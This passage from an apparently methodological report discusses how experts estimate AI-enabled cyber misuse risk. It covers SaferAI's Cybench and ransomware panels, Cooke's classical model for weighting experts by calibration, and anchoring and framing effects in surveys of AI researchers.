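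The schedule made this kind of influence hard to avoid. Because groups discussed each task before starting the next, only the first answers to the first task were independent. On later tasks, even the "first" estimates reflected what the group had said about easier ones. The five-minute discussions also gave each member of a group of four only 75 seconds to speak, enough to share a rule of thumb but hardly enough to examine it.

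The wording added to the confusion. Experts asked what defences the company had, how well the criminals could use language models, and how much time they had. The experts also differed on whether the model could solve the task reliably or had done so only once. SaferAI asked about "creating malware" but reported the answers as the chance of developing and deploying it. One expert remarked that the malware would probably be easy to detect, which matters a great deal for deployment but not for creation.

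The difficulty of a task did not always match its importance. Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the second and third tasks, although the fastest human team had taken three times as long on the third as on the second. One member found the third task more tedious and less creative, and thought the model in the previous question could be more useful for making malware. However, some participants felt tempted to raise their estimate with every new task.

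Finally, the experts gave single numbers instead of answering the four-part question. The uncertainty bands in the published chart therefore show only how much the experts disagreed. The two members of group B who said 38% may each have thought anything from 25% to 70% was plausible.

### Cybench since the pilot

When SaferAI ran the workshop, a model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical. The leading models could usually solve tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to about half an hour, and rarely anything harder. AI World puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 17% of the benchmark. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of a 35-task subset at the first attempt, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%. (AI World credits Opus 4.6 with about 100% only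 when it had up to 30 attempts.)

The pilot's curve therefore gives the same answer, 40% to 65%, for all the strongest recent models, however much they differ. Other tests have the same problem as Cybench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which hid a large difference in the two models' ability to develop exploits. Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos 5.1 lists newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which that model clearly beats Claude Opus 5. An analyst could repeat the pilot with tasks from one of these.

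The pilot's estimate for saturation can now be checked in principle, because criminals may have access to models of this kind. But doing so would be very difficult, since victims and security firms mostly see attacks that got far enough for someone to notice, not those in which the malware never worked.

### The ransomware panel

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed the guide more closely. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. They considered a scenario in which a professional criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in one of its public-facing applications, encrypts the company's data and threatens to publish it.

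The panel estimated ten parameters of the risk model rather than one step. These included the number of attackers, the number of attempts each would make and the damage per attack. For each parameter, the panel considered five levels of AI capability. SaferAI defined the levels by tasks from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The experts first answered alone, then met in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters, then answered alone again.

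| | Advice in the guide | Cybench pilot | Ransomware panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10–20 | 7 finished, 2 excluded | 9 |
| Questions per expert | Up to 20–30 | 5 | 50 |
| Form of answer | Four-part | One number | Four-part |
| First answers | All before any discussion | Before the discussion of each task | All before the workshop |
| Duration | 2–6 weeks | 2 hours | Weeks or months |

The experts disagreed much more about counts and amounts (attackers, attempts and damage) than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about counts and amounts also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

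The spread was wider for the number of attackers than for probabilities partly because, as SaferAI points out, a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a count has no such limit. If a step already works half the time, AI can at most double its success rate, but the number of attackers could increase tenfold. The experts may also know less about the number of attackers than about the steps of an attack, but the narrower spread for probabilities is weak evidence of that.

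Whatever its cause, disagreement about counts affects the result more than disagreement about probabilities. If one expert thinks AI raises a step's success probability to 60% and another says 90%, their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of 1.5. If one expects 60 attackers and the other 400, the factor is almost 7. In SaferAI's combined result, the average total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of very high values was pulling it up.

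### Did the experts know when they were unsure?

SaferAI had no true values to score the panel against, so it used a weaker test, checking whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. If nine equally informed people disagree, an expert far from the mean has reason to be less certain than one close to it. For each expert, SaferAI calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts followed the expected pattern, but at least one hardly did.

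A low correlation does not show that an expert is overconfident. Someone who has investigated dozens of ransomware attacks may be right to hold an unusual view with confidence, and the whole group may be wrong. SaferAI acknowledges both possibilities and treats the correlation as a test of coherence, not accuracy.

A high correlation can also mislead. Widths and distances are both large for answers in dollars and small for probabilities, so if the calculation mixes parameters, it will produce a positive correlation even for an expert who ignores the group. SaferAI also subtracted each expert's lowest value from the highest without putting the ranges on a common confidence scale. In the earlier example, a range 25 points wide at 60% confidence and one 37 points wide at 90% confidence expressed almost the same uncertainty. It would be safer to rescale the ranges before comparing them, and to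 compare them separately for each parameter.

Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, which implies that AI would hinder the attackers. Another gave the same value at all five levels of capability. Both are possible, since an expert might think, for instance, that the size of a ransom depends on what the victim can pay and not on the attacker's software. But SaferAI suspects that the first expert had ignored the baseline.

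SaferAI does not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The nine experts covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts.

### What a second team should change

The most useful change would probably be to ask experts directly about the point on which the pilot's groups disagreed. With a baseline of 25%, 75 out of 100 attempts fail without AI. If AI never turns a success into a failure, group A's final estimate of 72% implies that the model would turn about 62% of those failures into successes. Group B's estimate of 38% implies about 17%. A second team could therefore ask, "Of every 100 attempts that fail at this step today, how many fail because of a technical problem that this model could solve?" Investigators who have seen failed attacks could answer that from experience, but nobody can estimate the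 effect of a benchmark score that way.

Group B also argued that few criminals can use a model well. Experts should not have to guess about this, so the question can state whether the attackers have a ready-made agent that works by itself or have to build one around a model.

If the panel needs more than one group, the team should collect everyone's first answers before any discussion and let each group make its second estimates separately. One member of each group could then present its main argument to the other group, and everyone could answer once more. If the pilot's groups had moved closer together after such an exchange, the gap would have come largely from what each had happened to discuss. If they had stayed at 38% and 72%, the analyst would have known that the disagreement was real and that the report should include both figures.

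The ransomware panel's workload also needs cutting. Fifty four-part questions require 200 numbers per round, plus a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. Asking about three capability levels instead of five and interpolating between them would reduce the total to 30 questions, at the upper end of what Hemming and colleagues recommend. Dividing the parameters among several panels would also reduce the workload, but SaferAI's simulation needs all ten parameters from the same expert so that an expert's general pessimism about AI is reflected in all of them.

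Some of the time saved should go to estimating how many attackers there are, how many attempts they make and how much damage they cause, because those estimates differed most and affect the total most. These quantities depend on how profitable ransomware is and how criminal groups recruit, which a specialist in software vulnerabilities may know little about. Police investigators, insurers and people who negotiate with ransomware gangs would probably know more.

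The form can catch some mistakes by prompting experts to confirm and explain any answer that is below the baseline or identical at every level. It should not reject these answers, since the experts may be right.

Recruitment has to start early. About one in five of the people SaferAI approached for the ransomware panel took part, so a team that wants twelve experts should expect to invite almost sixty. A lighter workload might improve that rate. SaferAI offered $200 each to the people it invited to the two-hour pilot, and more than half agreed to take part.

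## Weighting experts by measured performance with Cooke's classical model

At the end of the Cybench pilot, one group of experts put the criminals' chance of success at about 72% and the other at 38%. SaferAI had no record of anyone's accuracy, so it could not tell which group deserved more trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed his classical model to deal with this problem. The model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear accidents, melting ice sheets, and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

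Experts answer every question, seed or target, with three numbers. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest number (the 5th percentile) and a 5% chance of lying above the highest (the 95th percentile), so these two numbers give a 90% range. The truth should be equally likely to lie above or below the middle number (the median). For example, an expert might answer "200, 400, 600" when asked in how many of 1,000 runs an agent completed a task.

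### Scoring calibration

The three numbers divide all possible values into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many true values fell in each band and compares these counts with the expected ones:

T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / Npₖ)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *nₖ* is the number of true values in band *k*, and *pₖ* is the band's stated probability. An empty band adds nothing to T. T is zero if the counts match the expected counts exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

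The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 0.83 means that the expert's answers are consistent with good calibration, not that the expert is 83% likely to be well calibrated.

Suppose Expert A answers ten seed questions, and the four bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so T is about 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because the actual counts must be whole numbers. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 1 and 4, which means that seven of the ten true values fall outside Expert B's 90% ranges, when only one would be expected to. T is 21.1, and the score is about 0.0001.

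The score falls faster with each extra miss:

| True values outside the 90% range | Counts in the four bands | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 |

An expert can also score badly when every true value falls inside their 90% interval. If all ten true values lie between the expert's median and 95th percentile, the score is only 0.001, because the medians are consistently too low.

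### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each seed question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that interval:

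information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where *rₖ* is the share of the interval that band *k* covers. The analyst averages this over the seed questions.

If the lowest number anyone gave in the question about 1,000 runs was 100 and the highest was 900, the extended interval is 20 to 980. An expert who answers "200, 400, 600" has an information score of about 0.5. One who answers "365, 400, 435" scores about 2.0, whether or not the true value is near 400.

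An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If Expert A's information score is 0.5 and Expert B's is 2.0, the products are 0.41 and 0.0002, and A gets 99.95% of the weight. B's answers are four times as informative, but A's calibration score is more than 8,000 times as high. Calibration scores within a panel commonly differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ by much less. As Cooke intended, an expert therefore cannot make up for poor calibration by giving precise answers.

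The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions into a single distribution, called the pool. Suppose Expert C has a calibration score of 0.31 and an information score of 1.0. A gets 57% of the weight, C gets 43%, and B gets almost none. If A sees a 20% chance that an agent would at least double the criminals' success rate, and C sees a 60% chance, the pooled probability is 37%.

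The full method also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool scores best. If that cut-off were above 0.31, C would drop out and the answer would fall from 37% to 20%.

Performance weighting often leaves very few experts with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies, and in 12 of them the performance-weighted pool had the same scores as the best single expert. An organisation that recruits ten people to get a range of views may therefore receive only one person's opinion.

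### How much ten questions can show

Ten questions are enough to tell A from B, but most differences between experts are smaller. A perfectly calibrated expert will score 0.55 or more about a third of the time and less than 0.13 about an eighth of the time. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one will score at least four times as high as the other about one time in six. If their ranges are equally wide, that expert will get at least four times the weight by chance alone.

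Luck can also hide overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two of the ten true values. Adding more questions reduces this problem, but slowly. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated experts whose ranges were 65% as wide as they should have been. Even with 30 independent seed questions, only 65% of these experts scored below 0.05.

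These calculations assume that the seed questions are independent, but questions about AI agents often won't be. If all ten concern the same new model, and it turns out to be better than anyone expected, nearly all the true values will lie above the experts' medians. Even an expert with sensible ranges will then get a very poor score because of a single surprise.

Calleo examined three social science studies whose seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. The 18 to 21 questions in each study carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although this estimate depends a good deal on the model of dependence between questions. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they will carry less information than about 15 independent ones, however many are added.

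Calleo's simplest correction divides T by the factor by which dependence reduces the effective number of questions. If the ten questions were worth only five independent ones, B's calibration score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.014, and B's weight against A would rise from 0.05% to about 6%. A would still get most of the weight, but the exact weights depend heavily on the assumption that the questions are independent, which few studies check.

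### Where seed questions for AI agents could come from

A seed question should be as close as possible to what the study is about, and the experts must not know the answer. A study of food prices after Brexit, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), had an unusually good match, since the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the target questions about future ones. For AI agents, there is no equally convenient record. These are the most promising sources, with invented examples:

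| Source | Example | Closest to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | In how many of 1,000 runs did the agent solve this hacking task? | Capability | The developer's staff may know |
| Benchmark scores not yet released | What percentage of the tasks does the new model solve? | Capability | Far removed from actual harm |
| Logs of minor failures | In how many of 100,000 runs did the agent skip a required request for permission? | Failure likelihood | The developer has to share its logs |
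| Incident counts | How many ransomware attacks will companies report to the police next quarter? | Number of attacks | Reports rarely show whether AI was involved |
| Uplift trials in progress | What percentage of participants with AI will complete the task? | Uplift | There are very few such trials |

Evaluation results and benchmark scores are the easiest material for test questions to obtain in quantity. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) show how to turn a benchmark into test questions. They removed one agent's success rate from the published results and asked language models to estimate it from the other agents' results. The ranges the models gave contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Human experts could answer the same kind of question if the missing score was not already on the internet.

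The number of runs behind a seed question also matters. A result such as 9 failures in 43 runs depends a good deal on chance, so a seed question about it would test whether experts allowed for chance, which experts are asked to leave out when they answer the target questions. With 1,000 runs, chance would typically move the result by only a percentage point or two, and the seed question would be much more like the target questions.

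Uplift trials provide the seed questions closest to what a misuse model needs. Parry and colleagues in effect asked such questions when they collected forecasts for the laboratory trial of novices. One trial can supply several questions because it measures a success rate for each task, with and without AI. But these rates all come from the same participants, so ten questions from one trial would be worth far fewer than ten independent questions.

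Seed questions cannot cover the rare, serious failures that worry people most, because nobody knows their true rates. An analyst can instead ask how often an agent skips a request for permission, and hope that experts who judge this well are also good at judging how often it destroys a company's backups. I know of no evidence on whether they are.

### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect knowledge of a subject. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and a colleague found that teachers at a technical training institution had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions than their students did. This supports taking seed questions from the experts' own field, but it does not show that someone who is good at one kind of question about AI will be good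 at another.

The record on AI gives some reason to doubt this method. In the laboratory trial, the virologists would probably have received little weight if the seed questions had been about success without AI, even though they forecast the uplift factor most accurately.

Seed questions about recent AI benchmark scores could cause a more systematic error. Most panels have underestimated AI's scores, so these questions would give the most weight to the members who think most highly of AI. If those members also most overestimate how much AI helps people in practice, the weights would favour exaggerated estimates of uplift. Nobody has shown that they do, but the analyst should check before relying on such weights.

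To check whether experts who accurately judge what agents can do in tests also accurately judge real-world outcomes, the analyst could ask both kinds of question, for example eight of each, and score the experts separately on each set. If the same experts do well on both, a single set of weights is defensible. If not, the analyst could use the capability scores only for parameters that depend mainly on capability. With eight questions in each set, however, much of any difference between an expert's two scores would be due to chance.

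### Performance weights against equal weights

The early comparisons strongly favoured performance weights, but they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* adds that the comparisons measured success as calibration multiplied by information, which is also the formula for the weights.

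A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the rest. *The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) did this for every possible split of the questions. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in the 2014 paper's code and applied it to newer studies. They preferred to use 80% of the questions to set the weights, because weights based on fewer questions are unstable and less like those in the full study. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts.

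| Analysis | Studies | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 (86%) |

These results are not independent, because the 49 studies include the 33, and the 62 include some of the 33. The percentages rise partly because the method changed. When Colson and Cooke used every division of the questions, as Eggstaff and colleagues did, performance weights did better in 23 of their 33 studies (70%). With either method, a result this good would be unlikely if performance weights had no advantage.

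The advantage is modest in size. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the questions that had produced them, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 3.4 times that of the equal-weighted pool. On new questions the ratio was 1.4, and it ranged from 0.4 in the worst study to 7.5 in the best. The numbers of experts and seed questions made little difference. The ratio depended mostly on how well calibrated the best expert was, and was only 1.1 when that expert's calibration score was below 0.05.

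That condition may be hard to meet on a subject as unfamiliar as AI agents. Calleo found that 75% of the experts in 45 published studies scored below 0.05, even though most of the studies were on better understood subjects.

### A narrower range or a more reliable one

Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights because their pools were more informative, although they scored lower on calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5.) In Colson and Cooke's data, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted pools, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

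For many purposes this is a good trade-off. A volcano observatory deciding whether to evacuate a town gains little from a range that includes almost every possibility. But someone deciding whether an AI agent is safe to release may care most about the upper end of the range, and equal weights keep the pessimistic expert in the pool. The 49 studies can't show which weighting is better for that decision, because multiplying calibration by information already fixes how much each counts toward the score.

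Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates, using the simple average of the experts' medians as the benchmark. They report that performance-weighted pools gave a "65% reduction" in prediction error, but their figures show that the benchmark's typical error was 1.65 times that of these pools, which is a reduction of about 39%. The benchmark's error was 1.46 times that of equal-weighted pools, a reduction of about 32%. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions, and performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Even that may be an overestimate, because the comparison appears to use the same questions that set the weights.

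### The dispute over the tests

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked in 2008 whether the advantage of performance weights would hold for new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the pool on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke recount that Lin and Cheng then applied the same approach to more studies and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

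Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the pool correctly gives a 50% chance of heads. If the analyst removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Each head also gets only a 32% chance when it is removed, so the pool does badly on all ten tosses.

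The example shows a real bias, because removing a result always shifts the weights away from the expert who predicted it. But it also shows a weakness of the method, because the weights are very noisy if a single toss can quadruple one expert's weight relative to the other's. The four-to-one weights would predict new tosses of a fair coin worse than equal weights would, though less badly than in Clemen's test.

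The weights in real panels can also depend heavily on which seed questions are used. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) took a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions and recalculated the weights for every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and his co-authors acknowledge that such tests support the method in general and not the particular weights in any one study.

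They also tested whether experts differ only by luck, in which case it should not matter who gave which answer. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. The real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced this result in two or three.

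The shuffling test is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and his co-authors conclude that it also refutes equal weighting, which I think goes too far. Someone can accept that experts differ and still prefer equal weights because ten questions are too few to measure the differences well. Only tests on new questions can show whether weighting experts by measured skill improves the answer.

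Critics have also objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts don't necessarily get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Colson and Cooke answer that the full weights, including the optimised cut-off, do reward honesty in the long run. That gives little assurance with only ten questions, and the cut-off may also reduce accuracy. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested the pooled judgements on new questions. Compared with equal weights, the error was 16% to 19% lower without a cut-off, but between 6% lower and 1% higher with an optimised one.

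These experts were artificial, and Calleo decided how many were badly calibrated. The result still makes sense, because choosing the cut-off that looks best on a few questions usually leaves one or two experts, so the pool loses most of the benefit of averaging. Weights without a cut-off also reduce the influence of someone like Expert B to almost nothing.

### Using the scores in an AI study

Researchers studying AI have made little visible use of performance weighting. SaferAI's two panels had no seed questions, and the larger surveys described earlier reported medians or unweighted averages. Touzet and colleagues cite Cooke's book and recommend training experts to calibrate their probabilities, which is different from weighting experts by performance. Lorenz and Fritz used the classical model's method of averaging distributions but gave every panellist equal weight.

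Adding seed questions would take the experts little extra work. Ten seed questions require 30 numbers, while the ransomware panel had to give 200 per round. Finding good questions would take the analyst much longer. The answer form would also have to change so that experts give a median and a 90% range for both seed and target questions, instead of answering the four-part question.

The analyst should decide how to calculate the weights before seeing the answers to the target questions. Otherwise the analyst could easily choose, perhaps without noticing, the version that gives the more convenient risk estimate. For a panel of about ten experts with ten seed questions about AI agents, I would report the equal-weighted result as the main one and the performance-weighted result, without a cut-off, beside it. The choice hardly matters if the two results are close, but if they differ a lot, the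 analyst should find out which experts cause the difference and which seed questions gave those experts their weight.

The scores can also show that no expert on the panel deserves much weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo re-analysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001, yet the method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Weights are relative and always add up to 100%, so an expert can get a high weight even if the whole panel is badly calibrated. A report that gives the weights should therefore also give the calibration scores of each expert and of the pool.

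The pool's score is useful even if the analyst keeps equal weights. If the pool's 90% ranges contained the true values for only six of ten questions about agents, readers would have good reason to think its range for an attack's success probability is too narrow. A developer could also cite the score as a small record of measured accuracy where the EU's Code of Practice calls for information on the accuracy of similar assessments.

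## Anchoring and question order

Seed questions often show that experts' ranges are too narrow. One cause is anchoring, the pull of a number someone has already seen on their later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in a group that saw it stop at 65. Participants could see that the number came from the wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

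People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little.

Anchoring can also distort estimates of combined probabilities. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row, with a 90% chance of red on each draw, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance, although the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws at 10% each, which wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the chance for one draw and adjust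 too little. An expert could therefore overestimate the chance that all five steps of an attack succeed, and underestimate the chance that an agent deletes the backups at least once in a year. It is safer to have the analyst combine the probabilities.

### Experts and house prices

Anchoring also affects experts. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had students and professional estate agents tour a house and value it, and varied only the listing price. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The valuations differed by $14,550, which is 48.5% of the $30,000 difference in listing price. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune gives 36%. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* revisits the question and reports 67% for estate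 agents.

Real estate agents who had inspected a house moved their estimates further toward the anchor than people who had watched a wheel. The agents may have been partly right to use the listing price, because the seller knows the house and the price usually contains some information. Most anchors in a study of AI risk also contain some information.

### Anchors in a study of AI risk

The most obvious anchor is the baseline. In the Cybench pilot, Murray and colleagues gave experts a baseline of 25%. Two of the seven first answers on the easiest task were 25% and 25.5%, and one on the next task was 25.1%. Nobody can judge malware development to a tenth of a percentage point, so these experts must have started from 25% and added little or nothing. They may have been right, because solving an easy task is weak evidence of how useful a model is to criminals. But if the baseline had been 40%,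 they would probably have answered about 40%.

Not every expert stays close to the baseline. On the ransomware panel, one expert's estimate was only a third of it. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have disbelieved it. Suppose the form gives a baseline of 30%, but an expert thinks the true success rate is 5% without AI and 10% with it. If the expert answers 10%, meaning that AI doubles the rate, the risk model will show AI cutting it by two-thirds. Asking for the expert's own baseline as well would prevent this error.

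Experts also anchor on their previous answer in a series. Some participants in the pilot felt tempted to raise their estimate with every new task, and the five experts who answered every task raised their final estimates in 17 of the 20 steps from one task to the next. One of them wrote of the last task, "I'll grade it a bit higher than the previous one."

Estimates should mostly rise here, since each question assumed a more capable model, but the size of the increases is in doubt. Experts may raise an estimate because they feel they ought to, even when the new task adds nothing, or raise it too little after a big advance because they started from their previous answer. We can't tell from the published answers which error was larger. Showing all the tasks at once may not help, because Murray and colleagues suspect that this also encouraged answers in rising order.

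Experts can anchor on published benchmark scores even when they are estimating something else. An expert who has just read that a model solves 82% of Cybench may move their estimate of the chance that its malware works towards 82%. The pilot described each model by its hardest task instead of its score, but experts then used the fastest human team's time as a guide. When experts forecast future scores, they naturally start from the current score. Adjusting too little from it would produce underestimates like those most AI panels have made, but expecting progress to slow down would have the same effect.

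### The pull of the group

Between rounds, experts see what the rest of the panel thinks. The table shows how answers in one of the pilot's two groups changed after discussion. Four people answered the first two questions and three answered the others.

| Task | First answers | Final answers | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 27–35% | 28–29% | 30% → 28% |
| Network Tools | 35–55% | 35–45% | 43% → 41.5% |
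| Unbreakable | 30–50% | 32–45% | 40% → 39% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 40–60% | 55–60% | 52% → 58% |
| Frog WAF | 65–75% | 70–75% | 70% → 72% |

The range narrowed every time, but the average moved by more than two points only once. This could happen if people simply moved towards the middle, or if they exchanged good arguments on both sides.

It is sensible for experts to move their estimates towards those of equally well-informed colleagues, but moving further than the colleagues' knowledge justifies is a bias. It can distort the average as well as the spread. Suppose three experts answer 10%, 20% and 90%, which averages 40%. If the first two move halfway to the average and the third refuses to move, the answers become 25%, 30% and 90%. The average rises to 48% because the third expert has gained influence, even though nobody has learned anything. One precaution is to show experts each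 other's reasons before the numbers, and to ask anyone who changes an answer which reason persuaded them.

### When a baseline should count

A baseline is useful evidence if it comes from a good source. Suppose an investigator thinks that a step of an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and the briefing gives a baseline of 20% from incident reports. If the reports are as reliable as the investigator's experience, moving to 40% is reasonable. If they cover only three companies, moving to 55% might be about right. If the baseline was a random number from a wheel of fortune, the investigator should stay at 60%. A baseline distorts the estimate only when it shifts the estimate further than its quality justifies. Analysts can rarely measure how much further, because nobody knows exactly how much weight the evidence deserves.

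The briefing should therefore include where the baseline came from and how good the source is. The pilot's 25% was itself a forecast, so an expert might reasonably give it less weight than a count of real attacks.

Reviewers can also anchor on a baseline. Murray and colleagues warn that reviewers who see a finished model may stay closer to it than they would if they had built their own. In SaferAI's check with falsified values, a reviewer who saw a false value of 85% suggested 60%. The false value may have pulled his estimate up, or he may have believed 60% anyway. Having several experts build separate models and then agree on one would avoid the problem, but it would take more work.

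### Two wordings of one question

The wording of a question can shift answers even when it contains no misleading number. The clearest evidence about AI comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

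Both wordings elicit the same information, but respondents put the date with a 50% chance 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. By comparison, the combined forecast moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

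*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations, and their forecasts differed widely. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. This is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap, with a 50% chance within 45 years for all tasks and within 122 years for all occupations.

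Question order may explain part of the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest cases first may have led them to give later dates. But only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and some may have taken "occupations" to include more physical work. These differences make the 69-year gap weaker evidence of a framing effect than the 17-year gap.

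Question wording can affect whether experts seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers that 49 researchers gave in 2016 and again in 2019. The change was statistically significant among those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities (p = 0.03), but not among those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years (p = 0.86). Both groups were small.

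A report should also preserve the wording of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to predict how the panel would later judge that progress. The Institute revised the text after readers objected. An expert who expects 23% of the panel to call progress rapid may be almost certain that most of the panel won't.

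### Remedies and their evidence

In the IDEA protocol, experts give their lowest and highest values first so that their best guess can't act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, to test whether the starting point matters. One group gave values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond. A second group saw the median answers and estimated the odds against the truth lying beyond each one. If both groups had judged alike, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1.

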